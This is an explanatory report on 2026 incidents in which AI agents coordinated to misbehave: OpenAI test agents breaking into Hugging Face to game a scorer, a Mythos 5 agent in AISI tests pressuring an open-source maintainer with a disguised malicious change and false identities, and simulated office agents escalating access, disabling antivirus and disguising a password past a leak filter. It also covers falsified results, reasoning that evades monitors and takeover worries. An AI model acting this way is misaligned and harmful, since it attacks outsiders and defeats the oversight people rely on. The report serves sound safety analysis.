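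The number of secrets measures how much access the agents could have gained, but they tried only some of that access. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, but the agents had got much deeper into its network than on 4 July, when they controlled only the package store.

### Limited effects on other companies

OpenAI found that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident. They used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. They had also broken into the sandbox on Modal, but Modal confirmed that they had not breached its platform or the barriers between its customers. From 9 to 13 July, agents stored stolen credentials and other files in a user's account at a storage service that OpenAI has not named. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the service beyond that account.

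The agents had taken dozens of keys to outside services from Hugging Face, so the damage could have spread further. One agent that obtained credentials for a cloud computing service noted that the board had not prohibited their use outside Hugging Face, and concluded that it was free to check what they gave access to.

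## Why hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined and how they divided the work

Many agents, including the one that considered itself free to try the cloud credentials, treated the message board as an authority on what they could do. OpenAI had given each of them a test to take alone, but within a day after the main board was created, they had coordinators, assignments and rules about who could change what. Most wanted a passing score on a test they could not pass honestly, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

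### How the investigators studied the agents

Most of the evidence on motives comes from Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At the end of July they started with about 80 transcripts, records of what each agent reasoned and did. OpenAI soon added about 200 more, but when the team traced a sample of messages about the attack, most of the agents that wrote them were missing from the set. OpenAI's own check put the coverage at roughly 30%. By the third visit, in mid-August, the team had about 1,300 transcripts and could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set.

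Many transcripts ran to millions of words and word fragments, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 in computing credits supplied by OpenAI. These analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. They wrote more than a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One analyst described a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had made too much of it, since the change had been approved on the message board. The investigators could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

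OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven agreed questions, which left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The team could not run the research model, so it could not test what the same agents would have done with a solvable task or without a board. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices. They stand by their conclusions and say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions.

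Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, were harsher. One, commenting under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that a report should not be called independent if its subject can redact it. Another objected that using one of the models involved as the analyst would fail badly if the models were scheming together. The second objection matters more for the findings on motives than for the message counts. A program can count messages fairly reliably, but deciding why an agent did something takes judgement, and the analysts were known to be biased towards excusing the agents.

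### A test that many agents could not pass

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent must use the named flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Agents are told that they will fail if they use any other route. The test's creators estimate that in 30–40% of the programs, the named flaw does not lead to the data. They did not intend this, but it can be hard to tell in advance what a flaw makes possible.

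OpenAI found 198 tasks out of 898 (22%) that no model had ever answered correctly. This share is lower than the creators' estimate, perhaps because agents sometimes got the right answer by a forbidden method. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700.

Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board. OpenAI had given some agents far larger budgets than its products allow, to measure the most its models could do. It attributes the pattern to persistence: the models rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more they turned to forbidden methods. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that an agent that runs for days has more time to come across the board than one that runs for an hour, even if both are equally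 inclined to cheat. OpenAI's comparison does not separate the two explanations.

Wijk and colleagues report that within four hours, agents on the board had found a way to produce the right answer to any ExploitGym task, so they could have passed almost at once. Most did not simply submit these answers, because they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer, the program that marks the answers, would also read their transcripts to see how they had reached them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, which means the agents broke into another company while trying to get round a safeguard that OpenAI was not using. In a later text quoted in *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI called the agents' reasoning "a failed metagame". The mistake was reasonable, because the test's public code does include a check of this kind, as one LessWrong reader pointed out.

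The agents' mistaken belief also gave them a shared goal. Those with different tasks had little reason to work on one another's programs, but a way to fool the scorer would help them all. Many had already seen the improper answer to their own task and called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find it in their transcripts and disqualify them.

### How the agents organised themselves

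About ten hours after the founding agent opened the main board, another agent joined with the same task and a much larger budget, and asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the new agent could take over its research, and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent read the file, skipped an inspection that the founder had already done, and began to delegate.

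This successor tried to make a cheat look like an honest pass and to hide that it had already seen its answer. It assigned other agents to work on replacing the programs under attack with easier ones, falsifying the record of an agent's actions, and interfering with the scoring. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 20% of all assignments on the board on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July. The recipients often passed parts of the work to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with the successor. Because the sample is small, the share among all agents could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

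No single agent ran the board, however, and the successor was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. It sent some assignments because Hugging Face's machines might host the programs used in the test, and seemed to stop pursuing this when agents found no connection. Other agents, including JAN183411, sorted the attackers into what they called "lanes".

Hundreds of agents were using the same shared systems, so they needed ways to avoid undoing one another's work. An agent could claim a task, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. In one case, a shared file vanished while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it because the rules allowed only the owner to write the file. It checked how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

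The rules often worked less well. An agent that proposed a riskier step gave others about 40 seconds to veto it, then went ahead. Another expressed alarm that someone had apparently overwritten its work despite a hold. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

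Agents sometimes developed these habits independently. Two of them invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and the investigators believe the second did not know about the first. Copies of one model that face the same clutter may well find the same solution. This makes it hard to tell from the board alone whether an idea spread through messages or many agents thought of it separately.

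The investigators worry that their AI analysts exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, so the report may overstate it. By 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could wreck the test of the agent that ran them. The successor appointed long-running agents as recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. They often argued that a poisoned agent had nothing to lose.

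One such agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent's reasoning included an "emotional check" and a wish not to throw away its remaining budget, but it concluded "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice". The investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

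Other volunteers did lose their runs. One agreed to try something that might crash it permanently, announced the test and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped within five minutes during a different experiment. In the surrounding 16 hours, no more than four agents stopped in any other five-minute period. The investigators did not have time to confirm that the experiment caused the seven agents to stop.

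Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some left notes for others as their budgets ran out. They sometimes called this behaviour altruistic in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding and only a few explicit trades of favours.

Yet several of the volunteers thought their chance of passing was already close to zero, so they believed they were giving up very little. One agent that saw more to lose cancelled its experiment minutes before submitting its answer, even though it had been the first to propose that kind of experiment. It had estimated the risk to its score at more than 10% and the chance that the experiment would help at under 5%.

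Obedience may also help explain why the agents joined. The reluctant volunteer had earlier reasoned that "We should obey collective." An agent trained to work in official teams may treat a self-appointed coordinator much like one that OpenAI appointed.

### Reasons for joining the attack

To find out why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, the investigators had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for recruitment, around 08:00 to 09:00 UTC on 11 July. This was a few hours after the first secrets from Hugging Face reached the board. The analysts could list more than one reason for each agent.

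| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts, from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
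| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

The agents averaged three to four reasons each, which suggests that the analysts counted a reason even when an agent mentioned it only in passing. When the analysts picked one main motive per agent, they chose getting information about the scorer for about 60% and getting solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they found the two motives hard to tell apart.

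The published accounts disagree about what the agents were mainly after. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions, and according to *Deviant Machines*, Hugging Face reached a similar view in its investigation. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the scorer mattered more, since many agents already had their answers or believed that their tasks had no honest solution. In a later text quoted in *Deviant Machines*, OpenAI also says that most agents already had the correct answer. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because 89 of the 100 agents also showed some interest in solutions or records. Many agents had no clear plan. JAN183411 reasoned that hidden logs from earlier attempts might contain something new and that it could "help broader ecosystem".

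Only 25 of the 100 agents cited an assignment or a division of labour. Most seem to have joined because they saw others making progress and thought the results might be useful, so removing the coordinators might not have stopped the attack from growing. Twenty-one mentioned helping peers, which probably understates how much the group mattered, since an agent that goes after a credential posted by a peer benefits from the group even if it doesn't mention this in its reasoning.

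The investigators found that of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined, though some took part only briefly. These agents made up at least 480 of the roughly 700 attackers, and the rest were newer arrivals.

That share is very high, but nearly all of these agents were already looking for a way to cheat when they found the board. The share therefore does not measure how persuasive the messages were, and it is little help in predicting how an agent with a solvable task would have responded to them.

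The agents did not mistake the attack for part of their assignment. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators often found agents acknowledging that their own or other agents' actions were unintended, and found none concluding that the actions were intended. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

### Refusals, a veto and no alarm

A few agents held back. One noticed that another had probably uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and decided to avoid it. Wijk and colleagues described no other complete refusal, but apparently there was at least one more. *Deviant Machines* quotes OpenAI's later text, in which an agent saw others gaining control of Hugging Face's machines and concluded, "clearly unethical. We won't".

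In another case, an objection on the board stopped an agent from writing to the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access. The agent had found email credentials in the hijacked Modal sandbox but was unsure whether writing to the owner would be appropriate, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Agent 38148c, which was itself central to the break-in, vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped it.

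An agent willing to break into a company's servers objected to a polite email, perhaps because training had made deceiving a person a clearer wrong than misusing a machine. The case shows that influence between agents can work in both directions, and that a warning from a peer can stop an agent. But agents rarely gave such warnings, and Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts seldom changed what an agent did.

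No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found ten possible cases of agents considering it, and the investigators judged three to six of them genuine, less than 0.5% of the agents studied. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to do it, and one noted that there was "No user" to tell. One agent that found an exposed private key sent a call for urgent containment to the board instead of alerting a human.

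This finding is harder to interpret because the agents had no obvious way to report. OpenAI had set them to work for days without a person to talk to, so even a conscientious agent would have had to improvise. But the agents improvised constantly for other purposes, and none looked for a way to report. Repeating the test with a simple way to contact a human would show how much of the failure to report was due to the lack of one.

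### What the incident shows about agents' goals

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which very persistent models were given impossible tasks and messages between agents drew others away from their goal. Nearly every agent that wrote on the main board was taking ExploitGym, which supports the idea that this test was unusually likely to cause trouble. OpenAI also reports that the tendency to break into other systems during the test can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. As a rough guide, a hundredfold fall would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and a single agent found the credentials that opened the way into Hugging Face.

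The word "rare" is harder to defend. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot ensure every task has an honest solution at the scale on which it trains models, and it deliberately made the research model persistent. A persistent agent is likely to look for help when it has a task it cannot solve honestly, so these events tend to occur together.

OpenAI's review of past training also found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. One agent had to set the time on a social media post, but its tools did not allow this, so it took control of its machine and changed the time. Training rewarded it for the result. Agents had already built message boards in May, and in small reproductions of the incident it took very little to get them to coordinate. A line listing a shared board was enough in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), and in *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) agents contacted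 one another much more often after a prompt said they had been trained to collaborate.

Anderson warns that a whole group of agents could start misbehaving at once, because copies of a model tend to go astray together. Misbehaviour may spread through messages between agents, or many agents may pick it up separately from something in their shared environment. A company that had tested only for models that secretly pursue one harmful goal everywhere would not have anticipated either case.

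The July incident shows signs of both routes. The two message boards of 8 July had separate founders, so the same difficulty apparently led separate copies to the same idea. The attack then grew after agents posted their successes. Nobody has measured how much each route contributed. Anderson says the strength of the spread is unclear, and he cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of bad ideas between agents is easy to mitigate for now.

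Anderson also claims that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. An agent with an ambitious goal is less likely to succeed alone, so it has more reason to recruit others. Within a group, an agent that acquires a more ambitious goal will seek more influence, which helps the goal spread. When companies try to shut these groups down, the most persistent and best hidden are the most likely to survive, and Anderson expects these to also be the more ambitious ones.

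Anderson describes the July evidence for this claim as mixed, because the group kept to the unambitious goal of passing a test. He calls the argument about goals changing within a group more speculative. He wrote while outside inquiries were still under way, and published on the same day as both OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues.

Their reports only partly support his argument. As he expected, agents looked for help because they were stuck, but they were stuck because their tasks were impossible, not because they were ambitious. Their goal was still a test score, but they became willing to use more extreme means, going from asking for hints to controlling another company's machines. The argument about survival also has a gap, because a group could survive a purge by being persistent or well hidden, without having larger goals than before.

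Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave a more alarming assessment in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), her personal view, than in the report she helped write. She wrote that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thought that within another six months agents would probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company, which could then draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch it.

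Part of Cotra's concern is that the agents tampered with evidence. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained results that an agent had falsified. Those the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That seems to conflict with the false results in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless OpenAI and the investigators were looking at different records. Cotra concedes that the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky, but she thinks they easily could have been if they had been worried about people instead of the scorer.

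One reader of her essay suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating and hiding information helped it do so. This explains most of what the agents did, including the attack itself. It fits less well with agents that gave up their own runs for others, unless they already expected to fail. Most of the volunteers whose reasoning is known did expect to fail, so the published cases cannot show whether the explanation is right. A better test would be to ask agents with a good chance of passing to give up that chance for the group.

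## Coordination between Claude Mythos 5 agents in UK government tests

In late July 2026, agents in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, made contact on GitHub, which anyone can read. At least two ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents on OpenAI's message board, by contrast, all ran on a single developer's models and met inside that developer's network. During the AISI tests, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software, but it seems to have acted alone.

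### A test with open internet access

AISI was comparing two versions of a cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, AISI tested seven models over 122 runs, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each run had one agent in a sandbox separated from AISI's other systems.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find their own way online. It had also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure the most the models could do. None of the agents tried to break out of its sandbox.

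According to OpenAI's statement about the tests, the agents had permission to attack only the simulated network. But AISI had not told them how they could use the internet, and had not forbidden them to deceive people. *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, an account of the incident by the risk-analysis company Chaos Labs, reports that in several runs a configuration error also marked the intended way in as off limits. The task seemed impossible for these agents, as it did for many in OpenAI's test. AISI thinks this pushed them towards forbidden methods, but it can't be the full explanation, because some agents with correct instructions misbehaved too.

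AISI found unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%. It counted 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 agents and two in a single GPT-5.6 Sol run. That leaves nine Mythos 5 runs, about 21% of that model's total. The other five models took no such action in 44 runs.

### The attempt on an open-source maintainer

Open-source software is code that anyone can read and suggest changes to. A maintainer decides which changes to accept. Accepted changes go into the next version, which everyone who installs or updates the software receives. Other developers may build the software into their own products, whose users also receive the changes, even if they have never heard of the original project. An attacker who gets one harmful change accepted can reach all these people without attacking them individually. This is called a supply-chain attack.

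In the most serious run, which lasted more than 30 hours, a Mythos 5 agent could not find a way into the simulated network. It searched GitHub for names connected with the exercise and found a project that shared a keyword with the exercise. It concluded from this and another coincidence that two unrelated developers were part of the test. The change it then proposed to one developer's project looked like a routine repair but contained malicious code.

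The agent created several false identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the change. It also emailed the developers and left hidden instructions for any AI coding tools they might use. SC Media identified the project as myNetwork and reported that another GitHub user, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer about the malware. The agent denied the accusation, edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and used a second account to back up its denial. The maintainer rejected the change.

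*AI Security Incident Case*, by the security company NSFOCUS, warns that the project's users would have been at risk if the maintainer had accepted the code. That was true of earlier versions of the code, but the final version depended on an address inside the simulated network and would not have worked elsewhere, according to Chaos Labs. The project was probably also small. In follow-up tests, Mythos 5 called it a "tiny hobby repo" and noted that each version had only a few downloads. The case shows that an agent will attempt a supply-chain attack, but this one would probably not have reached many people.

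Some of the agent's code ran outside the test when a member of the public, suspicious of one of its posts, tried the code in an isolated environment. The agent briefly gained control of that environment and looked for credentials, but found none. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended more on alert people than on technical barriers.

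### Contact between runs

The contact between agents began with a different Mythos 5 run. According to Chaos Labs, the agent in that run created 145 code repositories on GitHub and left an access token where anyone could read it. Agents in other runs found the token, took over the account and began using a shared repository as a message board, where they left one another instructions and credentials. One wrote rules asking the others to share any solutions and to be careful with a usage limit that applied to all of them.

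AISI also reports that an agent publicly offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse the accounts and materials it had left behind. Later agents reused them. This was collusion in the sense used here, since AISI had set up the runs to be separate. It is less clear whether the GPT-5.6 Sol agent colluded. OpenAI says the agent reused a token that another developer's agent had left public, but it could have done this without reading any of the messages or trying to cooperate. It later made a server on its test machine reachable from the internet, but according to NSFOCUS the setup did not work.

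AISI does not say in its summary how many of the 10 runs involved contact between agents. The details imply at least three: the run that exposed the token, another Mythos 5 run that used an account created by a different agent, and the GPT-5.6 Sol run. The true number may be higher, and an agent could also have read the messages without taking any action that AISI would count among the 19.

Contact between the agents makes the 21% figure for Mythos 5 harder to interpret. If some of the nine agents acted only because they found another agent's account, the figure overstates how often a Mythos 5 agent would do this unaided. To find out, AISI would have to repeat the runs so that no agent could reach anything another had left behind.

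Inheriting an account could remove a real obstacle for an agent. In later simulations, one Mythos 5 agent gave up on a supply-chain attack partly because it could not create a GitHub account. However, neither AISI nor Chaos Labs describes a case where contact helped an agent reach its goal. A reader who had studied AISI's technical report noted, in a comment under *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026), that Mythos 5 never solved the challenge in any run with unauthorised behaviour.

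The apparent supporters in the attempt on the maintainer were one agent using several names. AISI's technical report, in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), describes a second account created by the same agent. Some accounts make it sound like a group effort. Anderson writes that Anthropic agents "coordinated while pressuring an open-source maintainer", and Willison himself describes a second agent pretending to have reviewed the code.

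### Why Mythos 5 attacked a real person

Schneier read the prompt that AISI had given the agents and concluded that they had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. AISI researchers later ran experiments that help to test this view. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point just before the agent submitted its malicious change. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The team added up to 16 clarifications to Mythos 5's summary, including that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let it continue with simulated tools, so that it could not harm anyone.

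With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope when asked about it. But even with 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25.

These results partly support Schneier. An explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks, so clearer rules might have prevented the original one. But a loophole alone doesn't explain why the agent carried on when its notes made clear that the target was an outsider. Unclear wording is an even weaker explanation for the three attacks that went ahead despite the prohibition, although agents may give less weight to an instruction in a summary than to one in the original prompt.

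Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached conclusions that let it continue its task. It often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use such assistants. In some answers it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were simulated. All the clearly invalid arguments the team found were for the target being simulated. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such arguments, so a lack of ability does not explain the pattern.

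Mythos 5 frequently convinced itself that its target was legitimate, or did not consider the harm at all, whereas OpenAI's agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that nobody had authorised their attack. Mythos 5's behaviour may be harder to catch by monitoring an agent's reasoning. Anthropic found that its own monitor would probably have missed the behaviour in a similar incident during its tests, because the agent had justified its actions in its reasoning.

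The team also placed eight models in 100 simulated challenges to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for each of the other six models. The rate for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because its output described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of its runs. Newer Anthropic models rarely or never attacked, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, which may be the only reason they behaved better.

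These simulations began with a summary of failed attempts, so the 60% is not an estimate for ordinary use. They also tested agents one at a time, so they show that Mythos 5 can attack an outsider without encouragement from other agents, but not whether encouragement would make an attack more likely.

### Anthropic's response

Anthropic's first statements focused on the testing conditions. It told Axios that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). In a statement on X reported by Egypt Independent, it said that AISI had tested the models under "deliberately permissive conditions".

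Later in August, Anthropic accepted that its model was also at fault. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed this incident and those in Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. Anthropic then worked with AISI on the follow-up investigation and published its own analysis. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

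### A second developer's model and a public channel

Anderson calls the AISI case less egregious than OpenAI's. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and they took data. In AISI's tests, only a handful of agents are known to have had contact, their most serious attempt failed, and nobody has described coordinators or a division of labour among them.

The case does show that OpenAI's models are not the only ones that improvise contact with each other. OpenAI blames its own agents' behaviour partly on training them to work in teams. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models similarly, and that confirming this would help explain how readily the habit develops. He would be less worried if team training were the main cause. If agents instead learn to seek out others as a general strategy for difficult tasks, changing team training would not remove the habit.

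Some of OpenAI's agents had already used a public channel when they posted on a little-used German wiki. This case was new in that a credential passed from one developer's agent to another's. AISI could trace the credential because it was running both agents and had both sets of records. If two companies had been running them, neither would have had the full record.

A public channel is also harder to close. OpenAI wiped its first message board by rebuilding a package store it owned, but AISI had to ask GitHub to remove what the agents had left. Until GitHub did so, anyone who found the exposed token, including a human attacker, could have used it.

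On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, and staff traced it to the attempt on the maintainer. They stopped all the runs within an hour, three days after the unauthorised activity had begun. AISI did not learn that agents in different runs had been in contact until it reviewed the records of all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages.

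## Simulated company networks in which agents leaked data together

Two companies have built simulations to observe groups of agents, whereas OpenAI and AISI did not plan for their agents to meet, and investigators had to work out afterwards what had happened. In March 2026 Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reported that agents on a simulated office network had broken into a wiki, turned off antivirus software and got a password past a filter meant to stop leaks. In September, Emergence AI, a startup that builds agents for businesses, described simulated worlds in which agents lied, stole and tried to hide their activity. Irregular's published conversations show that one agent can talk another out of a refusal, but they are much less useful for judging how often this would happen in a real office.

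### A fictional company with three office jobs

Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes MegaCorp, an invented company with a working network of servers and applications. Irregular gave agents three routine jobs there. A Lead agent and its Analyst helpers looked up information in the company's wiki. A single agent saved files to a backup server at employees' request. An Author agent turned technical documents into social media posts, which a Reviewer agent checked and published. A data-loss filter scanned the Reviewer's outgoing posts for passwords and other secrets.

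The agents ran on publicly available models. The Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'* names the developers as Google, X, OpenAI and Anthropic. Irregular does not specify which model produced which result, so it is unclear whether all four developers' models misbehaved or one was responsible for most of the misbehavior. Nobody can rerun the tests on the same versions to find out.

In the wiki test, a user asked when MegaCorp's chief executive would step down and who would take over, then took no further part in the conversation. The answer was in a report that only administrators could open. The Analyst tried to open it, was refused access and apologised to the Lead agent for failing. Over several runs, the Lead agent replied with increasingly frantic messages, including a claim that "The board is FURIOUS!", although neither the user nor the Lead agent's instructions had mentioned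 an angry board. It then gave the Analyst a "DIRECT ORDER" to use every exploit it could. The Analyst found a flaw in the wiki software, gave itself administrator access and returned the restricted information.

The backup agent worked alone. An attacker posing as an ordinary user asked it to download a file that was malware, and the antivirus software blocked the download. Irregular writes that the agent was very likely to refuse at this point, but in one run it found an administrator's password, used it to turn off the antivirus software and saved the malware to the server. This was not collusion, but it shows that an agent can take these steps without encouragement from a peer.

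The third test comes closest to agents leaking data together. A malicious user demanded a post containing all the access details in a technical document, including an administrator's password, and falsely claimed that management had approved it. The Reviewer usually refused, but the Author had been told to keep going until the post was published, so it kept arguing. In one published exchange, it told the Reviewer that the decision was "above our pay grade", and the Reviewer agreed to the post. The filter then blocked it. In most runs the Reviewer stopped there, but in some the two agents decided that the filter was a nuisance and disguised the password in different ways until a version got through.

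Of the two agents, only the Author could run code and only the Reviewer could publish. The most elaborate disguise required both abilities, so neither agent could have produced it alone. The Reviewer was also supposed to act as a check on the Author, so once it changed its mind, the filter was the only safeguard left.

A person ordered this leak, whereas no human wanted the agents to break in during the attack on Hugging Face. The leak still counts as collusion because MegaCorp had paired the agents to write posts and had installed the filter to protect its secrets, and nobody, including the malicious user, told the agents to defeat the filter.

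In Irregular's three tests, the agents disclosed a company secret and a password, and left a server with malware on it and no antivirus protection. Any of these outcomes could have helped a human attacker do more damage, but the scenarios stopped before that point, and none ended in a large theft of personal data or an outage.

### How far the instructions pushed the agents

A shorter web version of Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* introduces the results with "No one asked them to." It adds that the agents' instructions "followed common patterns" and never mentioned security or hacking. Readers can check this in the full report, which prints the instructions.

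| Agent | Wording that pushed it | What the user asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agent | "Do not take no for an answer!" | The date of the chief executive's departure and the successor's name |
| Backup agent | "Don't accept errors for any reason" | A file, which was malware |
| Author | "NEVER STOP BEFORE THIS", referring to publication | A post with all the access details, backed by false claims of approval |
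| Reviewer | Accept the Author's posts "without too much critique" | The same post, passed on by the Author |

None of the instructions mentions hacking, but the Lead agent's instructions cast it as a demanding boss. They call it "a strong manager", tell it to be ruthless about requirements and warn it not to give in to its helpers' pleas. They also tell it to have the helpers work creatively around any obstacle, which would include the lock on a document they need.

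Some of the wording is ordinary. Developers often tell an agent that a task is important, or that it should try another approach after an error, because this makes it more likely to finish. Irregular offers little evidence that companies use the stronger phrases. It cites no survey of commercial instructions and acknowledges that it did not base its agents on publicly available agent code. It modelled the research team's structure on one that Anthropic has described, but its instructions to the agents could still be very different from Anthropic's.

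The instructions explain why the agents persisted better than they explain the methods the agents used. An employee whose manager refused to take no for an answer would probably not break into the company's files, and most would understand that the order did not authorize it. The Analyst either did not recognize this limit or recognized it and gave in to pressure.

The Irish Examiner's headline phrase, "Exploit every vulnerability", echoes what the agents wrote to each other, though readers could mistake it for an order from the researchers. The newspaper also reports that agents downloaded files that "they knew contained malware". In the published run, the agent knew that the antivirus software had blocked the file, which should have been warning enough, but it never wrote that it believed the file was malicious.

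Irregular's statement that the tests involved no adversarial prompting also needs qualifying, because it fits only the wiki test. In the other two, an attacker supplied the malware and a malicious user lied about management's approval. Irregular seems to mean that nobody instructed the agents to hack, which is correct but narrower. The full report also attributes the backup agent's behaviour partly to an attacker who calls the request urgent, but the published request is only "Please download" followed by a link. The urgency came from MegaCorp's standing instructions, and a company that instructs its agents this way would make an attack easier.

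Irregular lists four likely causes: freedom to run any command, instructions that encourage initiative, error messages that draw attention to security, and loops in which two stuck agents urge each other on. It published no tests that changed one cause at a time, such as a rerun of the wiki test with a calmer Lead agent, so its results don't show how much each one matters. It also warns, without giving results, that telling agents to be "creative but not malicious" would be unreliable. AISI's later work on Mythos 5 tested different wordings and found that an explicit prohibition stopped most attacks.

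It is also unclear how the second agent affected the outcome, because Irregular did not report making the same request of a single agent with both the Author's and the Reviewer's tools. A lone agent might have refused more often, since no other agent would have kept pressing it to comply, or less often, since no Reviewer would have objected.

MegaCorp's security was weaker than Irregular suggests. Irregular writes that MegaCorp "did everything right" by conventional standards and gave its agents only the access they needed. But someone had left an administrator's password where the backup agent could read it, which Irregular calls a common bad practice, and another password was in a document that the Author used for public posts. Real companies make the same mistakes, so these flaws don't make the tests unrealistic. But the breaches required carelessly stored passwords as well as persistent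 agents.

### No run counts and no rates

Irregular does not give the number of runs in any of the three tests, or the share in which agents misbehaved. The full report uses phrases such as "in most runs", "sometimes" and "rare", while the web version refers to "a meaningful fraction of runs". One agent persuaded another to do something harmful "in several instances" according to the full report, but "in one case" according to the web version.

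If "most" means more than half, fewer than half of the runs that reached the data-loss filter went on to try to get round it. The true share could be 40% or 1%, and that difference would matter a lot to a company deciding whether to use such agents.

A single success shows little about how often a behavior occurs unless the number of runs is known. If, hypothetically, the backup agent turned off the antivirus software once in 10 runs, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 0.3% to 45%. If it did so once in 1,000 runs, the interval would be about 0.003% to 0.6%. Irregular's description of the backup test is consistent with either result.

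### Emergence AI's simulated worlds

Emergence AI's experiments use a simulated town instead of an office. In the first season, published in May 2026, the company ran five towns from the same starting point for 15 days. According to *Emergence World* (2026), the agents could govern themselves by vote and make irreversible changes, including deleting an agent. The company's project page, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, lists more than 40 locations, live news, and weather that matched New York's.

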